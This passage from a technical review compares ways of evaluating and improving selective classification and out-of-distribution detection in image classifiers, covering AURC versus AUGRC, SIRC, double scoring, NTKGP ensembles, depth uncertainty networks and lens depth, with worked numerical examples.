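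This difference can reverse a comparison. Suppose two scores each rank the same six predictions, three of which are wrong. The first score puts the errors in positions 1, 5 and 6, and the second puts them in positions 2, 4 and 5. The first places the right prediction above the wrong one in six of the nine possible pairs, and the second does so in only five. The second still has the better AURC, 0.406 to 0.497, because its top-ranked prediction is correct, while the first has the better AUGRC, 0.208 to 0.236.

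Traub and colleagues found that on the CIFAR-10 test set, DeepGamblers, which trains a network to produce its own abstention score, had higher accuracy and a better ranking than the entropy of MC-dropout predictions, but a worse AURC. Four very confident errors, out of 446, caused the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure labelling mistakes.

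Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets. On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score moved from eighth place to third. The switch mattered less when CIFAR-10 was mixed with SVHN, and DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence ranked first there under both measures.

AUGRC is the better default for comparing rankings. AURC gives extra weight to confident mistakes, such as labeling a house number "truck" with near certainty, which is reasonable if those mistakes are especially harmful. But the extra weight comes from the small number of predictions retained at high confidence thresholds and is unrelated to the harm a mistake causes. A user who knows how harmful different mistakes are can include that in the risk directly. Retained error is still the figure to report at a chosen threshold.

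### A common test for detecting failures

Several of the same researchers had earlier recommended AURC. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) objected that four research fields, including OOD detection and selective classification, claimed to make classifiers safer but tested their methods separately. Their common protocol requires a single measure that reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking of its predictions. The tests must cover many causes of failure, from blur to new classes. When there is a classifier, the tests must count its wrong answers instead of checking whether each image is an outlier.

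Accuracy matters because some confidence methods change the classifier. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC_f on CIFAR-10 than the average softmax probability under MC-dropout. But MC-dropout also made the classifier more accurate. AURC, which reflects both effects, was better for MC-dropout (0.00523) than for ConfidNet (0.00532).

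The table gives some results from Jaeger and colleagues for a 13-layer CIFAR-10 network, with AURC multiplied by 1,000. The last two columns leave out misclassified CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | With CIFAR-100 | With SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 5.6 | 93.0 | 226 | 429 |
| Maximum logit | 6.4 | 94.0 | 221 | 421 |
| MC-dropout, entropy | 5.4 | 81.3 | 224 | 434 |
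| ConfidNet | 5.3 | 88.8 | 224 | 427 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 5.2 | 97.5 | 226 | 420 |
| DeepGamblers score | 5.4 | 88.8 | 243 | 422 |

The scores on the SVHN mixture are close together partly because even a perfect ranking would score about 409, given the network's accuracy of 94.35% and a test set of 9,000 CIFAR-10 and 26,032 SVHN images. Maximum probability scores 20 points above that minimum, and DeVries and Taylor's method scores 11 points above it. Their method's AURC is therefore only 2% lower, but its avoidable part, the excess over the minimum, is lower by nearly half.

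No method from the literature beat plain softmax confidence across the full range of tests. The maximum softmax probability, from a single run or averaged over MC-dropout runs, was best or close to best on familiar images and on every kind of altered image from a known class. On photographs from wildlife cameras, for example, it scored 62, compared with 143 for ConfidNet (lower is better). Methods designed for OOD detection did better mainly on new classes from a very different source, such as digits for an object classifier.

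Even that advantage did not always hold. With a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance scored 410 on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN mixture, slightly worse than maximum probability at 404. On Tiny ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance did better, scoring 185 against 208 for maximum probability.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax confidence look much worse than it is. When the largest probability is very close to 1, a computer may round it to exactly 1, so many predictions tie and can't be ranked by confidence. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AURC was 3.48 with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 0.95 with 64-bit. They recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before applying softmax.

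Tied confidence scores can also distort AURC. One earlier program ordered tied predictions arbitrarily, which added noise. Another let the error drop to zero below the lowest measured coverage, which favoured methods that gave many predictions the same top score. Jaeger and colleagues' corrected program treats tied predictions as a group and, below the lowest measured coverage, holds the error at the last measured value.

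### Leaving out misclassified photographs

Jaeger and colleagues propose removing every misclassified in-distribution image from the test set when measuring performance on novel classes. Their reason is that accepting these images improves a confidence score's result on the usual OOD test but worsens its AURC, so both measures mix the detection of new classes with the detection of ordinary mistakes.

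Removing photograph 4 leaves three correctly labelled photographs and two digits. AURC is then 0.197 for the softmax score and 0.130 for the distance score, and AUROC is 0.833 and 1, respectively. The distance score, which is the better detector of digits, does better on both measures.

After the removal, AURC therefore measures only how well a score detects novel classes, and it no longer conflicts with AUROC. However, the removal also excludes the confident mistake on photograph 4. An operator cannot remove such images in use, because identifying them would require the correct labels. On the original six inputs, the softmax score had the lower AURC.

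The size of the loss depends on how common digits are. With both full test sets and a threshold of 0.9, removing the misclassified photographs in the worked example lowers the retained error only from 23.3% to 22.6%. With 101 digits, removing them lowers it from 1.2% to 0.1%, because most of the errors were on photographs.

Jaeger and colleagues point out that their measure still penalises an inaccurate classifier. The more photographs it misclassifies, the more are removed, which increases the share of digits and raises AURC. This penalty is weak on the full mixture. If two classifiers rank every correctly labelled photograph above every digit, one with 90% accuracy has an AURC of 0.394 and one with 95% has 0.380, although the first makes twice as many mistakes on CIFAR-10. A separate column of results for familiar images shows those mistakes directly. But the two columns cannot be combined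 to give the AURC of a realistic mixture, since neither shows how the misclassified photographs rank relative to the digits.

### Adding a second signal to softmax confidence

Selective classification on a mixture requires only that correct predictions rank above everything else. The score need not separate digits from misclassified photographs, because the system should reject both. *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (Xia and Bouganis, 2024) uses this fact in SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), which keeps softmax confidence for detecting mistakes and adds a second score to rank unfamiliar images lower.

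The combined score is

C = −(S₁max − S₁) × [1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))].

- S₁ is the softmax score, and S₁max is its highest possible value, which is 1 for maximum probability.
- S₂ is a score that tends to be lower for unfamiliar images, such as closeness to the training images in the network's feature space.
- a and b control where S₂ begins to matter and how strongly. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar images, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. Neither setting needs unfamiliar images.

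Suppose S₂ has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar images, so a is 7 and b is 1. The table compares three images.

| Image | S₁ | S₂ | Combined score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, right | 0.90 | 10 | −0.10 |
| Photograph, wrong | 0.45 | 10 | −0.58 |
| Digit | 0.90 | 5 | −0.84 |

Softmax confidence alone cannot separate the digit from the correctly labelled photograph. SIRC gives the digit the same score as an ordinary photograph with a confidence of only 0.20. For images with a normal S₂, the factor in square brackets stays close to 1, so the ranking of correctly and incorrectly labelled photographs barely changes. If the digit also had an S₂ of 10, SIRC would do no better or worse than softmax.

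Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on 200 ImageNet classes with ten sets of unfamiliar images, including satellite images and microscope images of tissue. The table gives AUROCs for a 50-layer network, averaged over five training runs. The residual measures how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions in which the training images vary.

| Score | Right answers vs wrong answers | Right answers vs unfamiliar images |
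|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.904 | 0.915 |
| SIRC with maximum probability and residual | 0.904 | 0.929 |
| Entropy | 0.901 | 0.923 |
| SIRC with entropy and residual | 0.901 | 0.938 |
| Energy score | 0.821 | 0.927 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.929 |
| Residual alone | 0.476 | 0.584 |

Like the energy score, ViM is weak at detecting the classifier's mistakes. SIRC detects unfamiliar images at least as well as either score, with almost no loss in detecting mistakes.

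The formula also limits the damage from a poor second score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone had an AUROC of 0.381, worse than chance, but adding it to maximum probability lowered the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.955. A poor residual did more harm to ViM, which adds it to the energy score. On a set of plant photographs, ViM accepted 57% of the unfamiliar images at the threshold that retained 95% of correct predictions, while the energy score alone accepted 32%.

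SIRC cannot make softmax better at detecting misclassified familiar images, and it made almost no difference on unfamiliar classes that closely resembled the familiar ones, such as grasshoppers for a classifier trained on crickets. Xia and Bouganis found that each second score helped on some unfamiliar sets and not on others, so they also developed SIRC+, which combines several. Maximum probability was still best when misclassified familiar images accounted for most of the penalty.

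### Two scores with separate thresholds

SIRC merges two signals into one score and applies one threshold. Li and colleagues use two separate scores, each with its own threshold. One estimates whether the image is familiar, and the other estimates whether the label is right. The system retains a prediction only if both scores reach their thresholds.

Their first measure, DS-F1 (DS stands for double scoring), takes five steps.

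1. Choose one threshold for each score, and find the predictions that pass both.
2. Count the true accepts, which are retained in-distribution images with the right label. Every retained OOD input is an error.
3. Divide the true accepts by all retained predictions. This is precision, or one minus the retained error.
4. Divide the true accepts by all in-distribution images, including misclassified ones. This is recall.
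5. Compute F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), repeat for many pairs of thresholds, and report the highest value.

F1 simplifies to twice the number of true accepts, divided by the sum of the retained predictions and the in-distribution images. In the worked example, F1 is 0.824 at a threshold of 0.9 and 0.843 at 0.99. A perfect ranking could reach at most 0.974, because the 500 misclassified in-distribution images lower recall.

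For the six inputs, softmax alone and distance alone each reach an F1 of at most 0.75, because neither can retain all three right answers without also retaining one error. With a softmax threshold of 0.6 and a distance threshold of 0.5, the system retains exactly the three right answers. Softmax rejects photograph 4, distance rejects digit 1, and both reject digit 2. F1 rises to 6/7, or 0.857.

DS-AURC averages the retained error over all levels of coverage. Li and colleagues define coverage as the fraction of in-distribution images retained, so accepting a digit raises the error but not the coverage. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, and DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest retained error. In the example, the lowest error is 0% when the system retains one, two or three of the four photographs, and 25% when it retains all four, so the DS-AURC is 0.063. By the same calculation,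 softmax alone scores 0.188 and distance alone 0.271.

Measuring coverage on in-distribution images removes most of the unavoidable area. A system with 95% accuracy and a perfect ranking would score about 0.001, however many SVHN images the test set contained. The minimum for ordinary AURC on the full mixture was 0.385. Results from Li and colleagues and from Jaeger and colleagues are therefore on different scales, even though both papers call the single-score version AURC.

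### Results on OpenOOD

Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on OpenOOD's two near sets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and its four far sets, which include SVHN. The table shows AURC for each score alone and DS-AURC for the same score combined with maximum probability, both multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over three training runs.

| Score for familiarity | Near, alone | Near, combined | Far, alone | Far, combined |
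|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 202.6 | 202.4 | 368.1 | 367.6 |
| KNN | 220.8 | 197.3 | 347.1 | 334.7 |
| ReAct | 213.5 | 199.6 | 336.0 | 331.4 |
| ViM | 270.5 | 198.4 | 359.4 | 321.1 |
| Gram | 536.1 | 201.1 | 548.6 | 313.1 |

ReAct limits unusually large values inside the network before scoring an image, and Gram checks for unusual correlations between the network's internal features. Gram was the worst score in the table when used alone, but the best one to combine with softmax on the far sets. A score that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones can still be very useful when combined with one that can.

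The gains were much larger on far sets than on near ones. The best combination lowered the area by 15% on far sets and 3% on near ones, compared with maximum probability alone. The best DS-F1 rose from 57.0% to 59.2% on far sets and from 67.4% to 67.7% on near ones. On ImageNet, with a larger network, the area fell by 21% on far sets and 6% on near ones.

On the near sets, SIRC achieved most of the improvement with a single threshold. One version scored 198.5, compared with 196.5 for the best double score (lower is better). On the far sets it scored 349.5, much worse than Gram's combined result of 313.1.

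The choice of second score can also change which classifier looks better. With maximum probability as both scores, ordinary training had a DS-AURC of 367.6 on the far sets, compared with 427.0 for training on patched images (lower is better). With KNN as the familiarity score, patched training did better, at 312.5 compared with 334.7. DS-AURC therefore ranks a classifier in combination with its two scores.

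### Choosing thresholds on the test data

Li and colleagues prove that a double score can never do worse than either of its parts under these measures. Setting one threshold low enough to accept everything reproduces the other score on its own, and the search keeps the best pair of thresholds it finds. Double scoring therefore had to do at least as well as its parts in their comparison, so its doing best throughout is not evidence in its favour. The size of the improvement is informative, but the search uses the test labels, which nobody has when setting thresholds for a real system. Li and colleagues describe DS-AURC as "the optimistic bound of model performance under selective prediction".

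Another, fairer test used thresholds chosen on held-out CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10, and applied them to the CIFAR-100 test set mixed with MNIST digits. The table compares the resulting F1 scores with those from thresholds chosen on the test set itself.

| Score | Thresholds from validation data | Thresholds from test data |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
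| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Double scoring still came first with thresholds chosen on the validation data. This is better evidence than the guaranteed result, although it comes from a single pair of unfamiliar sets. Its lead over ReAct was 1.1 percentage points, while choosing the thresholds on the test data added 5.9 points. The best softmax threshold for the double score was 0.927 on the validation mixture and 0.371 on the test mixture, so a threshold chosen for CIFAR-10 objects would have discarded many correct answers on the test mixture with digits.

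## What the experiments show about conservative classifiers

In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh proved that a modified deep ensemble makes more conservative predictions than a standard one. They then plotted error-confidence curves for both kinds on mixed test sets to see whether the caution helped. It helped a lot when they mixed handwritten digits with letters, but when they mixed CIFAR-10 with SVHN, the result depended on a single training setting.

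### Three meanings of "conservative"

In the theorem, a conservative ensemble is one whose members' outputs vary more. Suppose two members choose between "cat" and "dog", and the logit for "cat" is higher by 1 in one member and by 3 in the other. They give "cat" probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95, so the ensemble's confidence is 0.84. If the differences were −1 and 5, their average would still be 2, but the probabilities would be 0.27 and 0.99, and the confidence would be 0.63.

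A classifier is usually called conservative if it has lower confidence, either on all images or only on unfamiliar ones. The error-confidence curve hardly distinguishes these two cases. The table shows the worked example at a threshold of 0.9. In the second row, every confidence is squared. In the third, only the confidence of the digits is lowered, until the same number of digits pass the threshold as in the second row.

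| Classifier | Correct answers retained | Photographs mislabelled | Digits retained | Retained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,900 | 100 | 2,603 | 23.3% |
| Less confident on all images | 8,450 | 50 | 1,200 | 12.9% |
| Less confident on digits only | 8,900 | 100 | 1,200 | 12.7% |

Squaring every confidence and lowering confidence only on the SVHN digits both nearly halve the error rate of retained predictions. Squaring only has the same effect as raising the threshold, and here it discards 450 correct predictions. Lowering confidence only on the digits improves the ranking of predictions by confidence without losing any correct ones.

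### How the modified ensembles work

The theory concerns networks with infinitely wide hidden layers. Before training, such a network has random weights and so computes a random function, f₀. Its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The covariance K(x, x′) measures how much the outputs at x and x′ vary together.

Training moves this function towards the targets. With squared error, a single training input X and its target y, the trained network's output at a new input x is

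f(x) = f₀(x) + w·[y − f₀(X)], where w = Θ(x, X)/Θ(X, X).

Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on another, and in an infinitely wide network it stays constant throughout training. With many training inputs, matrices replace the single numbers.

The average output over all random starts is w·y. The remaining part, f₀(x) − w·f₀(X), varies between ensemble members and causes their disagreement.

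A Bayesian posterior is the result of updating a range of plausible functions using the training data. For the formula above to give such a posterior, the covariance of the starting functions would have to be proportional to Θ, but it is K. The difference, Δ = Θ − K, comes from the weights in all the layers before the last. A standard deep ensemble trained with squared error therefore has no Bayesian interpretation, even at infinite width.

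Bobby He and colleagues add the missing part as a random function δ(x) with covariance Δ. To construct δ for each ensemble member, they draw a second set of random weights and set those in the last layer to zero. They then multiply these weights by the gradient of the untrained network's output, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each weight. They add δ to the network's output and keep it fixed while the network trains.

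The starting functions now have covariance K + Δ = Θ, so each trained member is a random draw from a Bayesian posterior. He et al. call these NTKGP ensembles. "GP" stands for Gaussian process, a random function whose values follow a joint bell curve. The extra function adds little to training time, but each member stores three sets of weights instead of one.

### Proposition 2

According to Proposition 2, the covariance of an NTKGP ensemble's predictions minus that of a standard deep ensemble is positive semidefinite, so the NTKGP ensemble's variance is at least as large at every input. The average prediction is the same for both.

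With exact targets, adding δ to the network adds δ(x) − w·δ(X) to its trained output. This term is independent of the rest of the output, so its variance adds to the total. Since a variance is never negative, adding δ cannot reduce the total variance.

The next table gives an example with one training input. K and Δ both equal 1 when an input is paired with itself and r when the new input is paired with the training input. The variance is then 1 − r² for the standard ensemble and twice that for the NTKGP ensemble.

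| New input | r | Variance, standard | Variance, NTKGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the training input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Similar to it | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Very different from it | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

The added variance is largest for unfamiliar inputs. But the variance doubles for every input, so the ranking of the three inputs by variance stays the same. In real networks, K and Δ have different shapes, so the ranking can change, but the proposition does not guarantee that it improves.

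The proposition assumes infinitely wide layers, training with squared error, and enough members for the ensemble's variance to equal its theoretical value. It also compares ensembles trained on the same targets. A second part covers noisy targets and makes the comparison with "randomised prior" ensembles, whose members train on slightly altered targets with a penalty on their weights.

Neither part concerns softmax confidence. He et al. write that no one can say in general when more conservative predictions help, because real models are always misspecified. They expect them to help where standard ensembles are overconfident, such as when the data have changed since training.

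Their experiment on flight delays fits this expectation. They trained on the first 700,000 flights in a chronological record of 2008 and tested on five later batches of 100,000. NTKGP ensembles predicted slightly worse than standard ones when the test flights were very similar to the training flights, but their predictions worsened less as the test flights became more different.

### Digits mixed with letters

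For image classification, He and colleagues trained each network with squared error to output a number κ for the correct class and 0 for the others. They then fitted a temperature for each ensemble on a held-out tenth of the training images and used it to convert the outputs into probabilities.

The first experiment used the same pair of datasets as the original deep-ensemble plot, MNIST digits and NotMNIST letters, and counted every prediction on a letter as wrong. Each ensemble had ten networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, and the experiment was repeated five times. At a confidence threshold of 0.6, the NTKGP ensembles had over 15% lower error than every baseline, including standard deep ensembles and randomised priors. On MNIST alone, the NTKGP ensembles' error rate was about 0.2 percentage points higher, or roughly 20 more mistakes per 10,000 digits.

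Lower confidence on all images probably does not explain this gain, because each ensemble's temperature was chosen to best fit held-out MNIST digits, which should keep its confidence on familiar images close to its accuracy. Entropy histograms also showed that the NTKGP ensembles were much less certain about the letters. The MNIST experiment therefore supports calling these ensembles conservative in the most useful sense, which is that they are less confident on unfamiliar images, though they were also slightly less accurate.

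These networks were simple enough for He and colleagues to calculate the infinite-width posterior directly, and its results closely matched those of the larger NTKGP ensembles. The larger variance in Proposition 2 is therefore a credible cause of the ensembles' more conservative predictions and lower error.

### The same test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

For CIFAR-10, He and colleagues used Myrtle-10, a convolutional network with 100 channels per layer. They trained each member for 100 epochs and again counted every prediction on an SVHN digit as wrong. The confidence intervals come from five independent runs.

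The NTKGP ensembles and one type of randomised prior had the lowest error on CIFAR-10. On the mixture of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the error-confidence curves did not clearly differ, and the entropy histograms differed much less than they had on the letters. This is almost the reverse of the MNIST result, where more cautious predictions lost some accuracy on familiar images but had a much lower error on the mixture.

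The CIFAR-10 result does not contradict the theorem, since 100 channels are far from infinitely many. The theory also assumes that the weights barely move during training, which He et al. acknowledge is less realistic for a network that has to learn useful image features. They could not check how close their CIFAR-10 ensembles came to the infinite-width posterior, because calculating it for Myrtle-10 would have taken too much computation. Still, the result shows that a guarantee of larger variance at infinite width is not enough to predict a lower error curve for a practical network.

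### The effect of the target scale

The size of δ relative to the targets matters, because training cannot change δ. In the main experiments, He and colleagues chose the target scale κ separately for each method. They measured the mean squared output of the untrained networks, multiplied it by the number of classes, and tried values of κ² around the result. They kept the value with the best accuracy on held-out familiar images.

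This procedure may have hidden part of the difference between the methods. An NTKGP network starts with larger outputs because of δ, so it also gets larger targets. The table uses invented numbers for ten classes.

| | Standard ensemble | NTKGP ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of an untrained output | 1 | 2 |
| κ chosen for each method | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Untrained output relative to κ | 32% | 32% |
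| Common κ | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Untrained output relative to κ | 16% | 32% |

When each method has its own κ, the random part starts out equally large relative to the targets in both methods, whereas the proposition compares ensembles with the same targets. Choosing κ separately cannot fully explain the similar curves on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because He and colleagues chose κ in the same way for MNIST and still found a large difference between the methods.

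In an appendix, He and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiment with the same value of κ for all methods, again with five runs. The NTKGP ensembles now did better than the baselines on the mixture and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues explain that a larger κ tends to make predictions more confident. They see a trade-off in most of their experiments, with confident predictions doing better on familiar data and cautious ones on unfamiliar data.

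The common κ, which was the untuned starting value for one version of the NTKGP ensemble, may have disadvantaged the baselines. If it was larger than the values that suited them, it probably made them too confident on the digits and raised their error on the mixture. This is an inference from the set-up, since the appendix shows the baselines at only one common value.

Two details make the inference less certain. First, He and colleagues also left the spread of the initial weights untuned, and its value, designed for standard networks, would have favoured the baselines. Second, the printed formula sets κ equal to the average of Θ(x, x), whereas their usual procedure starts with κ² at ten times that average. The two give the same κ only if the average is 10. If the average was lower, the common κ was smaller than the NTKGP ensemble's usual starting value and may have suited the baselines better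 than it first appears.

The appendix experiment tests the theorem more directly because every ensemble had the same target scale. The main experiment is more useful for choosing a method because each method had a κ suited to it. It found no clear advantage for NTKGP. A stronger comparison would vary κ for every method and plot the error on CIFAR-10 against the error on the mixture. This would show whether NTKGP ensembles offer a better trade-off between the two errors or only a more cautious point on the same curve.

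### Whether more variance is better

Kobayashi and Vilimelis Aceituno (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, identified two sources of noise in the variance of wide ensembles and found that removing part of this noise improved OOD detection in trained ensembles. More variance therefore may not always help, and the total disagreement among ensemble members can matter less than whether it is concentrated on unfamiliar inputs.

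Follow-ups from 2025 test related methods rather than repeating the NTKGP comparison. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) added uncertainty to each ensemble member by replacing its trained weights with a distribution around them. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture and built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members. Their tests included CIFAR-10 classifiers, with SVHN and CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar datasets.

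The added uncertainty helped single networks on familiar data but usually harmed large ensembles. Jordahn and colleagues ranked five methods by the log probability they gave to the correct answer, averaged over all their datasets, with 1 as the best rank. For single networks, SWAG, which estimates a distribution from the weights a network passes through during extra training, had an average rank of 1.4, and ordinary training had 4.6. For ensembles of 20 networks, SWAG's average rank worsened to 3.1 and that of ordinary training improved to 2.2.

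The ensembles with added uncertainty did slightly better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, but often did worse on familiar data. Accuracy was similar across all the ensembles, so the worse results came mainly from the probabilities rather than the predicted labels. These findings, from newer methods and many more trained networks, support the trade-off that He and colleagues described, but they do not show how NTKGP ensembles would compare.

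*Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar posterior from one trained network. The method replaces the network with an approximation that is linear in its weights, shifts the weights randomly, and retrains the approximation from each new starting point. The retrained approximations form an ensemble that takes much less computation than training every member from scratch. This makes NTK-based posteriors more practical, but it does not show whether their extra variance helps on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

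### A network that averages over its own depth

A classifier can also be too cautious, as Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, found with the same pair of datasets. Their depth uncertainty network (DUN) makes a prediction at each of several depths in a single network and averages the predictions:

p(k | x) = q₁·p₁(k | x) + q₂·p₂(k | x) + … + q_D·p_D(k | x).

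Here p_d is the prediction at depth d, and q_d is a weight that the network learns during training. Disagreement between depths lowers the confidence, much as disagreement between members does in an ensemble, but the network runs only once per image. For CIFAR-10, Antorán and colleagues used a 50-layer network with 13 possible depths.

The researchers rejected increasing fractions of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN mixture, starting with the predictions of highest entropy, and plotted the accuracy of the rest. They counted every SVHN prediction as wrong and averaged the results over five training runs. A standard ensemble of five networks did best. The depth uncertainty network (DUN) was underconfident and could not separate the CIFAR-10 images it was very uncertain about from SVHN digits.

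The cause was the weight the DUN gave to shallow depths. If the deep layers have 80% of the weight and give "frog" a probability of 0.95, while the shallow layers have 20% and give it 0.30, the confidence is 0.82 instead of 0.95. Antorán and colleagues replaced the learned weights with exact ones, calculated from the whole training set with the network in test mode. The shallow depths then had almost no weight, and the DUN moved ahead of dropout to second place, with a result within the margin of error of the ensemble's.

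The plot's horizontal axis is the fraction rejected, so lowering confidence without reordering the images would not have changed the curve. The shallow depths must therefore have lowered confidence on some photographs more than on some digits. The AUROC results, which use entropy as the score, show a similar pattern. The ranges are standard deviations over the five runs.

| Method | Error on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 and SVHN |
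|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 5.1% | 0.89 ± 0.01 |
| Dropout | 5.1% | 0.90 ± 0.01 |
| Ensemble of five | 4.2% | 0.93 ± 0.02 |
| DUN, learned weights | 5.6% | 0.84 ± 0.06 |
| DUN, exact weights | not reported | 0.90 ± 0.03 |

The DUN with learned weights was conservative on the wrong inputs. It had a worse AUROC than a single ordinary network and a higher error rate on CIFAR-10. Using the exact weights fixed the ranking, but Antorán and colleagues tried them after seeing the poor result on this mixture, so the second place may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The exact weights did not improve the results of any of their other experiments. When SVHN was the familiar set and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar one, AUROC was slightly lower with the exact weights (0.90 compared with 0.92).

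### Lens depth

A score can also assign low confidence to unfamiliar images without changing the classifier. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification*, use lens depth, which measures how central a point is within a group of points. Lens depth is the fraction of pairs in the group for which the point is at least as close to each member as the two members are to each other.

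Four points on a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 3, form six pairs. A new point at 1.5 meets the condition for four of them, so its lens depth is 0.67. A point at 3.5 has a lens depth of 0 because, for every pair, it is farther from the more distant point than the two points are from each other.

Nguyen and colleagues apply this to the network's internal features, using up to 1,000 training images from each class. The confidence score is the highest lens depth among the ten classes. They replace ordinary distance with Fermat distance, which is the smallest total over all routes between two points by way of training points, where each step adds its length raised to the seventh power. One step of length 2 adds 2⁷, or 128, while two steps of length 1 add only 2 in total. Distances are therefore short through densely populated parts of a class and long across gaps, which lets the score follow classes with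 irregular shapes.

The experiments tested five separately trained 18-layer networks on the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets and counted every SVHN prediction as wrong. Accuracy was plotted against the percentage of images rejected, as Antorán and colleagues had done. In all five runs, accuracy rose each time that percentage increased.

This rise is fairly weak evidence. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 95.0%, but the curves start at about 26%, and a score can make them rise by doing little more than ranking digits below photographs. The plot includes only the lens-depth curves, so it can't be used to compare lens depth with softmax confidence on the mixture. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that images with greater depth are more typical and therefore easier to classify. The plot hardly tests this claim, because most of the errors in the mixture are on digits.

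Lens depth reached an AUROC of 0.936 ± 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, compared with 0.926 ± 0.002 for distance to the nearest training images on the same networks. An ensemble of five networks had reached 0.933 ± 0.008 in the earlier study by van Amersfoort and colleagues, too close to lens depth to call either one better. These results support calling lens depth "conservative" in the third sense, lower confidence on unfamiliar images, at least for digits. Lens depth does not change the classifier's labels, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not fall when the system retains every prediction.

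### What caution costs

A plot of accuracy against the fraction rejected shows how many correct answers a conservative classifier discards, which an error-confidence curve does not. If a classifier labels 9,500 photographs correctly and has an accuracy of 80% after rejecting 70% of the full mixture of 36,032 images, it retains 0.80 × 0.30 × 36,032, or about 8,650 correct answers, and loses about 850. The same calculation is impossible for the curves in He and colleagues' experiments without the number of predictions retained at each threshold.

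The number of correct answers lost in rejecting unfamiliar images depends on how well the score separates them from familiar ones. In Li and Shelhamer's equal mixture of corrupted photographs and digits, the threshold with the best mixed accuracy rejected about six digits for every correct answer lost with UniEnt, and about four with SoTTA. These figures use maximum probability as the score. Entropy generally gave a higher mixed accuracy, so changing the score can preserve more correct answers without retraining the network.

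*Open Horizons* (2025) tested stricter thresholds, which rejected 95% of the images from unknown classes. Two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, retained fewer than 16% of the images from known classes. A CLIP model retained between 48% and 62%, depending on the score, and did best with the energy score. At the same rejection rate for unknown images, the convolutional networks discarded many more known ones because their scores for the two groups overlapped more.
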